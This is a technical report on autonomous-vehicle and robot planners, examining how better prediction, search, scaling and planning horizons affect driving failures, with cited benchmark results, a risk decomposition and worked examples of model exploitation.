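# When more capable planners reduce or increase risk in autonomous control systems

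## The planner's place in a control system, and what capability and risk mean

A planner is the part of an autonomous machine that chooses its next course of action. In a driverless car, it picks a path and speed for the next several seconds. In a warehouse robot, it picks the movement that brings the arm to a parcel, and in a drone, it picks the flight path around a mast. This report is about whether better planning makes such machines safer.

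A more capable planner often makes an autonomous vehicle safer. But it plans from sensor data, toward a goal engineers specified, and in places where a company chose to send the vehicle. A more capable planner makes fuller use of all three, including any flaws in them.

Self-driving companies disagree about a version of this question. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, head of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said that better AI cannot fully compensate for inadequate sensing. Axios pointed out that this argument suits Waymo, because strict safety standards favour a company with a 15-year head start. Tesla is taking the opposite approach, using only cameras and a single neural network that converts raw images into steering commands.

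### One control cycle at a junction

A driverless car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic in a country where people drive on the right. A van is coming towards it, and a pedestrian stands at the crossing on the far side of the turn.

The cycle starts with sensing. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and the colour of the lights, lidar (ranging by laser) measures shapes and distances, and radar tracks speeds through rain and fog. Software then uses the readings to estimate where the van is, how large it is, how fast it is going, and where the lanes run.

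The system then predicts what other road users will do. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo models that take in five seconds of history and predict the following eleven seconds for eight road users jointly. A planner's planning horizon is how far ahead it evaluates its own actions. Its world model is what it uses to predict the results of a given action, and may be a few equations of motion, a large neural network or a combination. Model error is the difference between what the world model predicts and what then happens. At this junction, a van could arrive half a second earlier than predicted, or a pedestrian could step out when the model predicted she would stand still.

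The planner next generates candidate trajectories, each a timed series of positions and speeds. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) describe PDM-Closed, a simple and rather successful planner. It generates fifteen candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane (the centreline and a metre to either side). For the car at the junction, the useful candidates are roughly to go now, creep forward, or wait for the van to pass.

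The planner simulates each candidate plan in its world model and scores the result. PDM-Closed scores collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort, and whether the car stays on the road and faces the right way, then chooses the plan with the highest total. This score is the planner's objective. Nobody knows how to write "drive well" as a formula, so designers use a proxy objective, a set of measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. The objective also determines how much margin the chosen plan keeps, meaning the distance, time, braking force or stability that the car holds in reserve against error. For example, a turn may count as collision-free whether it leaves four seconds before the van arrives or only two.

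Some systems put a safety filter after the planner. This separate component checks each command and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Waymo's version, which is itself partly AI, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

A controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan before new sensor readings show whether the van has slowed, and the cycle repeats. This constant replanning is a large part of why driverless cars can work with mediocre predictions. A mistake about where the van will be in five seconds does little harm if new readings correct it after one second, unless the car is already across the van's lane.

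A robot arm's cycle has the same parts. Cameras and joint sensors locate the arm and the parcel, and a model predicts how the parcel will shift when the gripper closes. The planner scores several ways of reaching for the parcel, and a motor controller executes the start of the best one before the next camera frame comes in.

The operating domain limits the whole cycle to the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is permitted to work. The planner does not set these limits. If a car's operating domain excludes this junction, the car never has to judge the van.

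### Kinds of planner

The oldest kind of planner follows hand-written rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, which is still widely used, keeps a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. Engineers can read such rules and often prove properties of them, but they have to think of every situation in advance. Niendorf and Agon (2021) complained about this in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, when their team at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, moved away from rules.

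Online optimisation, which engineers usually call model predictive control, solves a small mathematical problem afresh in every cycle. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, use, the planner looks for the controls u₀, u₁, … that minimise

J(z₀, u₀) + J(z₁, u₁) + … + J(zₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(zₙ), subject to zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, uₖ).

Here z is the state of the car (position, speed, heading), J is the cost of each step, F is a cost on where the car ends up, and n is the number of steps to the planning horizon. The function f is the world model of the car's own motion. The predicted paths of other road users add constraints that keep the car out of certain regions at given moments. If f or those predictions are inaccurate, the planner still finds the best plan for a problem slightly different from the one on the road.

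An imitation planner learns from recordings of human drivers. Niendorf and Agon's planner was a single neural network trained this way, and early versions cut across lane boundaries in turns and left the road. The team suspected that the training data included too few turns, and after they added more, the planner handled turns much better. The method's persistent weakness is drift. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a small deviation takes the car into positions that careful human drivers rarely get into, so the network has few examples of how to recover and its next error tends to be larger.

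Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The planner acts and receives rewards or penalties, and training adjusts it towards the actions that earned more reward. Crashing real cars is expensive, so Waymo does this part in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Someone still has to write the reward, which Distelzweig and colleagues list among the method's main difficulties.

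Language models are the latest addition, and they bring general knowledge that driving logs don't contain. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but a model that combines vision and language can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own, so in its cars they provide guidance to a faster system.

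Working systems mix these approaches freely. *Mosaic* (2026) has a separate category for hybrids of rules and learning, and even Niendorf and Agon's network had a thin layer of rules on top, for example to make the car stop a minimum distance short of a red light. The term "end-to-end", which dominates the current argument, can mean one network from camera to steering wheel, but Guan and colleagues point out that many influential systems described that way still contain explicit maps, objects and safety filters.

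### Capability and how engineers measure it

From here on, capability means how well a planner achieves the objective its designers gave it, whether or not that objective is a good one.

Engineers can make a planner more capable in several ways, which are easily confused. They can make its predictions more accurate. They can have it search more widely, by comparing more candidate plans, or more deeply, by following each plan further into the future. They can use a larger model, or train it for longer on more driving data. They can also refine its inputs, with sharper sensors, or its outputs, with a finer choice of speeds and steering angles.

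Distelzweig and colleagues separated two of these. They gave several planners perfect predictions, meaning the actual future movements of everyone nearby, and scored their driving in simulation from 0 to 100. None improved significantly. PDM-Closed normally uses a very crude prediction, that everyone else will continue at constant velocity. In simulations where the other traffic replayed its recorded movements, perfect predictions raised its score only from 92.8 to 93.8. It scored 41 with no prediction at all, so the crude prediction gave it nearly all the benefit of a perfect one. A more elaborate planner, DTPP, got worse with perfect predictions, falling from 37 to 25 on a set of 80 difficult scenarios.

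Width did better, but only width of the right sort. Quadrupling PDM-Closed's candidates from 15 to 60 moved its score on the difficult scenarios from 41.9 to 43.0. When the researchers added candidates that changed lanes, 60 of them scored 63.7. (That benchmark also gives credit for lane changes, so some of the gain may be better navigation and not fewer crashes.)

Model size is no more reliable as a guide. Bouzidi and colleagues shrank several prediction networks, one by 86%, and found that in some cases the car drove as well or better with the smaller version.

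These distinctions matter for safety because each improvement depends on a different part of the system. Better sensing removes error before it reaches the planner. A longer planning horizon makes the planner rely more on the later part of the forecast, where model error has accumulated. A wider search finds more good plans, but also more plans that the world model wrongly rates as good; choosing one of those is called model exploitation.

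An easy way to test whether a planner has become more capable is open-loop evaluation, which compares the planner's output with recorded driving and never lets that output change what happens next. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) lists typical measures, such as the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the one the car took. Waymo likens the method to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. *nuPlan* (2021), the benchmark behind many of these experiments, gives the decision to finish overtaking or drop back as one that open-loop evaluation cannot test, because it depends on what the other drivers do along the way.

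In closed-loop evaluation, the planner acts in simulation or on a road and has to deal with the consequences. The results can differ greatly from those of open-loop tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between closeness to recorded driving and closed-loop score. UniAD stayed closest to the recordings but had the second-worst closed-loop score, 37.7 out of 100, while a planner that strayed further scored 65.9. Newer open-loop metrics, which check the planned path for collisions and for leaving the road, were much better predictors, ranking eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop scores. However, eight planners is a small sample, and all of the closed-loop driving was simulated.

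Even a closed-loop score measures capability, not safety. The driving score in that study multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so a planner that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian can still get half the full score. SafeDrive, which had the best open-loop collision record of the eight planners, came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the protocol behind those figures counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure, so the reason is unclear.

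### Risk as a product of three factors

Risk here means expected harm: how often hazardous situations arise, times the chance that one of them ends in harm, times how severe the harm is. Road-safety research has used this breakdown for decades. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes it as

expected number injured = exposure × (accidents ÷ exposure) × (injured ÷ accidents).

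The equation is true by construction because its terms cancel. It is useful because people who apply it have to say which factor a safety measure changes. Nilsson uses the word "risk" only for the middle factor. The legal definition in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* doesn't separate all three factors. It combines the probability of harm with its severity, so exposure is part of the probability.

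A planner can improve one factor in risk while its users worsen another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 left turns across traffic a day, one turn in 100,000 ends in a crash, and half of crashes injure one person. The fleet then causes about 1.8 injuries a year. A new planner halves the chance of a crash, which reduces injuries to 0.9 a year. Pleased with the results, the operator stops routing its cars around awkward junctions, and the fleet now makes 3,000 such turns a day. Injuries rise to 2.7 a year, even though each turn is half as likely to end in a crash as it was with the old planner. If many of the new junctions are on faster roads and each crash injures one person on average, the figure is 5.5.

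The planner can also improve the third factor. A car that brakes half a second earlier may still hit the van, but at a lower speed. The operator can instead use the same skill to accept smaller gaps, which shrinks the margin and may return the chance of a crash to its original level.

If human drivers would otherwise have made those 3,000 turns and crashed more often, the fleet has reduced harm overall even though its own count went up. Comparing rates is therefore right for trips that replace human driving, but misleading for trips that nobody would otherwise have made. UN News (2026) reports that new United Nations rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. A fleet could meet that standard at every junction and still increase the total number of people hurt if enough of its trips are new.

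Nilsson remarked that researchers rarely study how a safety measure changes the amount of traffic. The planner experiments above don't study this effect either, because a benchmark runs every planner through the same scenarios and so holds exposure constant.

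## How better prediction and planning reduce driving failures

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. If the planner detects the conflict four seconds before impact, the car can stop by braking at about 1.7 m/s², as it would in ordinary traffic. With one second left, it must brake at about 7 m/s², which is close to the tyres' limit on a dry road, and any further delay would cause a crash. Earlier detection therefore lowers the chance that a hazardous situation ends in harm.

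### What a better planner does before a crash

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for early detection inside driving networks by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a network's internal activity. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last ten time steps, about one second before impact. They found this pattern in a planner trained by imitation and, with much less data to support it, in one trained by reinforcement learning. These crashes therefore happened partly because the planners did not anticipate the danger early enough.

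The team then edited the networks' internal predictions about other vehicles and used a second probe to read the car's planned path. The path changed in 113 of 181 cases across three networks, which suggests that the planners use their forecasts. Only 34 of those cases involved correcting a real mistake. In the rest, the team added a false conflict to test whether the plan would avoid it. The probes also read plans rather than actual driving, so the results are stronger evidence about how planners work than about how many crashes better forecasts would prevent.

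A wrong forecast can also make a planner react to a conflict that doesn't exist. In one example, a network mispredicted the motion of a car travelling parallel on the left and planned a curved path when a straight one would have been fine. When the researchers corrected the prediction, the planned path straightened. The same kind of error can make a car brake for a pedestrian who was never going to cross, which wastes time and surprises the driver behind.

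Detecting a conflict is of little use unless the planner has a good alternative to choose. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, the planner with fifteen candidate trajectories, and tested it with parts removed. The full planner scored 92 out of 100 in closed-loop simulation. It scored 89 without its choice of lane positions, 88 without its choice of speeds, and 86 without forecasts of other road users. (Distelzweig and colleagues' much lower score without predictions came from simulations where other traffic couldn't brake for the car. In this test it could, which probably explains part of the gap.)

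### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether making a planner larger and training it longer on more data is enough to make it drive better. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

Predictions improved with more computation for all the main kinds of road user, including pedestrians and cyclists. Sampling more possible futures from a trained model, up to 1,024 instead of 8, also brought the forecasts closer to what happened. The gains from extra samples shrank, however, and eventually a larger model predicted better with the same computation.

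To see whether better predictors also drive better, the team gave models from this series a short extra round of training, so that each one planned for a single car along a given route. Each simulated drive lasted 30 seconds. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, and learned models that could react to the car controlled the rest. Ten times a second, the planner sampled 128 trajectories and chose the one with the lowest value of

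average distance to all 128 trajectories − α × (its own progress − average progress of all 128).

If α is zero, this rule picks the most typical trajectory in the sample. A higher α favours trajectories that get further along the route. The setting matters because models can differ in how assertively they drive, and a timid model may avoid collisions just by hanging back. The team therefore tuned α separately for each model. They counted the scenarios in which the planner got much further than the human driver had, and those in which it got much less far, and adjusted α until the ratio between the two counts was about the same for every model. (They appear to have tuned α on the same scenarios in which they later counted failures. With only one number to adjust per model, this probably makes little difference.)

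The number of failures then fell as training computation rose, along a curve of the form

failures = K + a × Cᵇ,

where C is computation, b is negative, and K is a constant that extra computation doesn't remove. If b were −0.3, to take an invented figure, ten times the computation would halve the failures above K, and another ten times would halve them again. The team doesn't establish what K consists of. For a similar constant in the prediction error, they suggest limited data, repeated passes over the same examples, and information that the perception software discards before it reaches the model. They also caution, when discussing their open-loop distance measures, that it would take a much wider range of computation to establish a power law.

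This is good evidence that scale improves driving as Waymo measured it. But Waymo counted a scenario as a failure if the planner caused a collision, travelled much further than the human driver, or travelled much less far. The published curve combines all three, so the total can fall while collisions rise. Suppose a small model goes much too far in 40 scenarios, not far enough in another 40, and causes 10 collisions. A larger model reduces the first two numbers to 20 each but causes 15 collisions. Total failures fall from 90 to 55, and the ratio of "too far" to "not far enough", which α controls, stays at one to one, but collisions rise by 50%.

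Nothing in the study suggests that this happened. A model that predicts people's movements better should usually cause fewer collisions with them, and the tuning of α makes it hard for a planner to improve its total just by driving slowly. Still, only a separate collision count would show whether larger planners crash less.

### Collisions counted separately

Jeon and colleagues, who published that count, trained small planners on increasing numbers of recorded traffic scenes. They trained some planners by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, then tested them in simulation on new scenes. The table gives the share of drives in which the car hit another vehicle or left the road, and how much of the distance to its goal the car covered.

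| Training scenes | Imitation: hit a vehicle | Imitation: left the road | Imitation: distance covered | Reinforcement: hit a vehicle | Reinforcement: left the road | Reinforcement: distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 56.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 74.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 88.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 80.9% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 98.6% |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 81.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

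With reinforcement learning, collisions fell by three quarters while the car covered nearly twice as much of the distance. More cautious driving can't explain both changes, so this is the clearest case here of a more capable planner that is also safer in simulation. The imitation planner also improved but then levelled off, and increasing the number of training scenes eightfold from 10,000 did not lower its collision rate.

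The reinforcement planner also got more training as the number of scenes grew, from 100 million simulated steps to a billion, so the gain came from scenes and training together. These are also research models. The recorded scenes last nine seconds, so a collision in 2.3% of them would mean a crash every six or seven minutes of driving.

The planners' skill also depended partly on shortcuts. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the planners left the road more often. More training data reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

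A car can also make more progress with fewer collisions. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that refines the output of an existing planner. On 220 simulated routes, it cut the collisions of a planner called VAD from 117 to 97 even though the car got further along its routes, so collisions per kilometre fell from 8.2 to 5.6.

The researchers then switched off parts of the system on 36 of the routes. Without the term that rewards progress, collisions dropped from 10 to 2, but the car finished only 15 routes instead of 22, and its overall driving score fell from 63.6 to 53.1. When they removed a geometric check on whether a path is clear, collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven hardly changed. The check therefore made the car safer with almost no loss of progress, whereas the progress term helped it finish more routes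 but caused more crashes. The section on safety margins discusses this tradeoff.

An overall closed-loop score can hide this difference. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners and found that the closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the open-loop progress score and 0.45 with the open-loop collision score. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them.

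### The dispute over open-loop gains

Waymo's team concluded from their scaling curves that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop driving, though earlier research had suggested otherwise. If so, developers could improve planners against recordings, which takes much less computation than simulation, and expect safer driving to follow.

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested several learned planners against the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from 2000. In its usual form, the rule sets the car's acceleration to

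a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the car should keep. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration fades as the car nears its target speed. That is the whole driving policy, apart from a search for which lane to follow. It still beat every learned planner from earlier research in closed loop, and it had the worst open-loop score in the comparison.

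| Planner | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, forecasts and search) | 92 | 93 | 42 |

PDM-Open, the team's own learned baseline, had the best open-loop score even though it received only the centreline of the lane and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. In one scenario, the rule-based planner got a low open-loop score for taking a different lane from the human driver, although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open correctly predicted the human's lane, but in simulation its small errors built up until the car drove off the road.

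Another of the team's planners shows that an open-loop score can rise without any change in driving. The simulator's controller used only the first two seconds of each plan, while the open-loop test scored eight seconds. The team therefore had a neural network adjust PDM-Closed's plans only beyond the two-second mark. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the car drove exactly as before.

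Better planning did help in these experiments. PDM-Closed adds forecasts, more candidate plans and a scoring step to the Intelligent Driver Model, and these additions raised the closed-loop score from 77 to 92. Closeness to a recorded drive, however, failed as a measure of capability. The experiments had limits, which the team acknowledged. They used one simulator, perfect perception and detailed maps, and PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes. In the reactive tests, the surrounding cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which made them unrealistically passive.

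In their 2025 report, Baniodeh and colleagues argued that studies comparing different planners change the architecture, model size and training objective all at once, so nobody can tell which change broke the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results. Their team at Waymo kept a single simple architecture and changed only its scale, and open-loop and closed-loop results improved together. Wang and colleagues consider the two findings compatible because, in their reading, the correlation holds within one family of models but not between families.

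The reply is fair as a criticism of league tables, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the link sometimes breaks inside a family too. When Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open the car's past motion as well as its current state, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38. The architecture and training objective were the same. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, longer imitation training gave the lowest open-loop error of its family, but it also added more at-fault zero scores in closed loop than any of the comparable changes. (The effect on the average score was too small to distinguish from noise.)

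The most direct challenge comes from *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025). The researchers trained networks that convert camera images directly into a three-second path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Open-loop error kept falling as the data increased, but with diminishing returns. They estimated that improving the smaller of their two networks by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours.

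In closed-loop simulation, the distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area grew with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, which is well under a minute of driving at motorway speed. Using a larger planning component did not change that limit, and neither did altering the training images to make the simulator look more familiar to the network.

The test covered only two motorway scenarios with little traffic, so it measured lane-keeping but not collisions. But the plateau is harder to dismiss because lane-keeping made up 92% of the selected training data and showed the strongest open-loop gains. The team partly attributes the plateau to the drift common to imitation planners. Thousands more hours of people staying in lane contain few examples of recovering from that drift.

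Waymo's planner differed in several ways that could explain its better result. It received processed information about the scene instead of raw images, had about 55 times as much data, and chose among 128 trajectories instead of producing one. The way Waymo measured failure could also explain the result. Two of its three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress, so a planner that found a safe but much quicker way through a junction would have counted as failing. The closed-loop measure is therefore partly a measure of imitation, which is also what the models were trained to do, so it is unsurprising that the two improved together.

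How closely a planner matches the human path can be a misleading measure of its safety. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of a planner called TransFuser on up to 70 million video frames. When the training data grew from 70,000 frames to 70 million, the smaller version predicted the human path better and the collision rate of its planned paths fell by nearly half. On the full dataset, the version with 7 billion parameters predicted the human path slightly better than the one with 50 million, but its collision rate was 14% higher. That difference may not mean much, because the test set had only 100 scenarios. The near-halving is more persuasive, and it came from more data rather than a larger model.

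Li and colleagues also trained other planners to predict both future camera images and the driver's actions. On the full dataset, this cut one planner's collision rate by 20% and another's by 16%. They suggest that a large network can learn much more about how traffic moves from images than from a handful of path coordinates. But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good plans, as the next section explains.

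### Training planners on their own mistakes

If recordings contain too few recoveries, an obvious remedy is to let the planner drive during training, which is called closed-loop training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares a model trained this way with one trained on recordings, in six-second simulations of a busy intersection. When each model followed a single plan throughout, both collided in under 1.5% of runs. When they replanned every half second, the model trained on recordings collided in 14% of runs and the closed-loop model in 5.8%.

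Frequent replanning corrects mistaken forecasts, then, but it may also give an imitation planner more chances to drift.

Reinforcement learning gives a planner this experience directly. In *RAD-2* (2026), a system that combines reinforcement learning with a learned trajectory scorer had a collision rate of 23% in safety-critical simulations, compared with 53% for the ResAD baseline. The at-fault collision rate fell from 26% to 9%. The at-fault rate matters because a simulated car can also be in crashes it didn't cause, such as when a replayed vehicle hits it from behind.

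Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a planner without recorded human trajectories. First, a teacher network, which received every vehicle's exact position, learned by trial and error in traffic made up entirely of copies of itself. Then a student network, which received only simple rendered images of boxes and lane lines, took control of all the cars. Wherever the student ended up, the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from there, so the student learned to recover from its own errors. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's visual processing to real camera images.

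In a photorealistic simulator, this raised the average driving score of one planner from 20.7 to 33.2 out of 100, compared with the same architecture trained on human driving. A stronger planner's average rose less, from 35.7 to 38.5. Its score rose from 34.6 to 51.9 on scenes of medium difficulty but fell from 32.5 to 21.6 on the most extreme ones.

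## How stronger search exploits errors in the planner's model

An accurate world model can still lead a planner to a bad plan, because every forecast used to rank the candidates contains some error. The planner usually drops plans that the model underrates, with little loss, but plans that it overrates move up the ranking and the machine may carry them out. So even when the model is right on average, the top-ranked plans tend to be worse than they look. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

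A planner that compares more plans is more likely to choose one that its model badly overrates, because a larger set is more likely to contain such a plan. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even if nobody intends it, because the planner chooses the plan with the highest score and the scores are uncertain.

### A worked example

Some candidate plans for the car waiting to turn left in front of a van would leave no clearance, so the car would scrape the van. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world model predicts each plan's clearance with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2 m, and that the planner accepts a plan only if the predicted clearance is at least 0.5 m.

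For an unsafe plan to pass, its forecast has to be 2.5 standard deviations too generous, which happens 0.6% of the time. If the planner compares N unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0062)ᴺ.

| Unsafe plans compared | Chance that at least one passes | Required clearance that would hold the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.47 m |
| 10 | 6% | 0.62 m |
| 100 | 46% | 0.74 m |
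| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.85 m |

A clearance rule that works well for one plan is therefore almost useless for a thousand. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones almost never occur, and going from 10 plans to 1,000 requires only another 23 cm of clearance. But if one forecast in 10,000 is wrong by several metres, a set of 1,000 unsafe plans will include at least one such forecast 9.5% of the time, and another 23 cm is too little to cover an error that large.

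The example assumes that the errors of different plans are independent. But if the model misjudges the van's speed, it misjudges the clearance of every plan in the same direction. If all plans shared one error, the chance would stay at 0.6% however many plans the car compared. Real errors fall between these extremes, and they are probably most independent when the plans differ a lot, for example when they use different gaps in the traffic.

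The example also assumes that the planner prefers an unsafe plan whenever one passes the clearance check. This is plausible if the objective rewards progress and treats clearance as pass or fail, because cutting in close to the van is quicker than waiting for it. If the objective also rewards extra clearance, the planner will nearly always choose a safe plan with 2 m to spare. The 99.8% is therefore the chance that an unsafe plan is available, and it equals the chance that the planner chooses one only if this assumption holds.

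Unlike wider search, better prediction makes this car safer, although both make a planner more capable as this report defines the word. If sharper sensors halved the standard deviation to 0.1 m, an unsafe plan would pass only with an error of five standard deviations, and the chance of that happening for any of 1,000 plans would drop to about 0.03%.

Many planners also use search methods that can lead them towards the model's errors. The cross-entropy method, which most of the experiments below use, samples a batch of action sequences, scores them in the world model, keeps the best and samples the next batch around those. If one region scores well only because the model is wrong there, later batches concentrate on that region. By contrast, PDM-Closed's fifteen candidates all follow the lane at ordinary speeds, and the 128 trajectories in Waymo's scaling study came from a network trained on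 human driving. Both planners search mainly among familiar kinds of plans, for which forecasts are more likely to be reliable. That may be why quadrupling PDM-Closed's candidates did no visible harm.

### How far ahead to plan

A longer planning horizon increases the number of possible plans and makes each plan's score depend on later, less reliable predictions. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting loss in performance in 2015, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) restates and extends that bound.

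The bound applies to a small world with a fixed number of states and actions. The planner learns how the world behaves by counting what followed each action in each state. It then works out the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that is best in the learned model, and uses it in the real world. A discount factor γ sets how much the future counts, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 100 steps. The planner can deliberately plan with a smaller discount g, such as 0.9, which shortens its view to about ten steps. Compared with the best possible policy, it then loses at most

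(γ − g) × R ÷ [(1 − γ)(1 − g)] + 2R ÷ (1 − g)² × √[log(2 × S × A × P ÷ d) ÷ 2n].

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning. It is zero when g equals γ, and R is the largest reward available in one step.

The second term is the loss due to model error. Here n is the number of times the data include each action in each state, so the term shrinks as data accumulate, but only in proportion to 1/√n. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the small chance that the bound fails to hold. P is the number of policies that could be best under some possible learned model. If g is zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the model is irrelevant and P is 1. A larger g allows more policies, up to A^S. Arumugam and colleagues estimated that in random worlds with ten states and two actions, where that maximum is 1,024, P grows gradually with g, to about 20 at g = 0.99.

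The formula is easier to read in terms of horizons. Write H for the full horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), h for the horizon the planner uses, 1 ÷ (1 − g), and e for the square root. The bound then simplifies to

R × (H − h) + R × 2h²e.

Each additional planning step reduces the first term by the same amount but increases the second by a growing amount, because h is squared there. The total is lowest at h = 1 ÷ (4e), if we ignore the slow change in P. Since e is proportional to 1 ÷ √n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon. The table shows the bound for H = 100 and R = 1, again with invented values of e.

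| Model error | h = 10 | h = 25 | h = 50 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 92 | **87.5** | 100 | 200 |
| e = 0.005 (4 times the data) | 91 | 81 | **75** | 100 |
| e = 0.0025 (16 times the data) | 90.5 | 78 | 62.5 | **50** |

The same long horizon that suits the best model is the worst choice for the poorest one.

As a guarantee, the bound is very loose. The most that a planner can lose in this example is 100, so a bound of 200 promises nothing. According to Arumugam and colleagues, the bound favours the full horizon in their ten-state worlds only above 900,000 samples. (They also state that below 50,000 samples it favours not looking ahead at all. The formula gives a best horizon of about 25 steps at that point, so this figure is probably a slip.)

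The pattern appears with far less data. Arumugam and colleagues built models of these worlds from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each, using 1,000 datasets of each size. Intermediate planning horizons gave the best results in the true world, and the best horizon got longer with more runs.

They also proved a version that covers any limit on the set of policies a planner considers, including a limit on search width. The loss is at most the value lost by excluding good policies, plus twice the model's largest error in evaluating any policy in the set. The error counts twice because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one in the set, each by that amount. Adding policies to the set can only reduce the first term and increase the second.

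Another way to limit the planner is to have it plan as though random actions will replace some of its own. A plan that works only if everything goes exactly as predicted then scores badly. In the ten-state worlds this had almost the same effect as a shorter horizon. (Robust control, which plans for the worst error within stated limits, is a matter for the section on safety margins.)

A shorter horizon has a drawback for driving, because a planner that plans only one second ahead can't brake gently for a stopped vehicle.

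### Longer horizons in simulated machines

*HaM-World* (2026) combines a learned world model for simulated machines with a planner that uses the cross-entropy method. To test the effect of the planning horizon, the researchers trained the model with a horizon of six steps, then kept the trained model fixed and changed only the horizon. The table gives the total reward, where higher is better.

| Task | 6 steps | Best horizon tested | 20 steps |
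|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |

Planning further ahead helped a little on two tasks, but only up to a point. On the finger task, it badly hurt performance, and the model's prediction error was about eight times as large at twenty steps as at five.

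This fits the theory, but some of the drop may come from a poorer search rather than from one that exploited the model's errors. The planner seems to have sampled the same number of action sequences at every horizon, although at twenty steps it had to cover more than three times as many decisions. The training sequences were also only eight steps long, so the longest plans relied on forecasts longer than any the model was trained on. The researchers give no spread for the horizon results, and they measured reward, not safety.

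Six steps can be enough because this planner replans after every action, much as the car at the junction replans constantly. But replanning corrects only the starting point of each plan. The world model still has the same errors, and the search may find them again.

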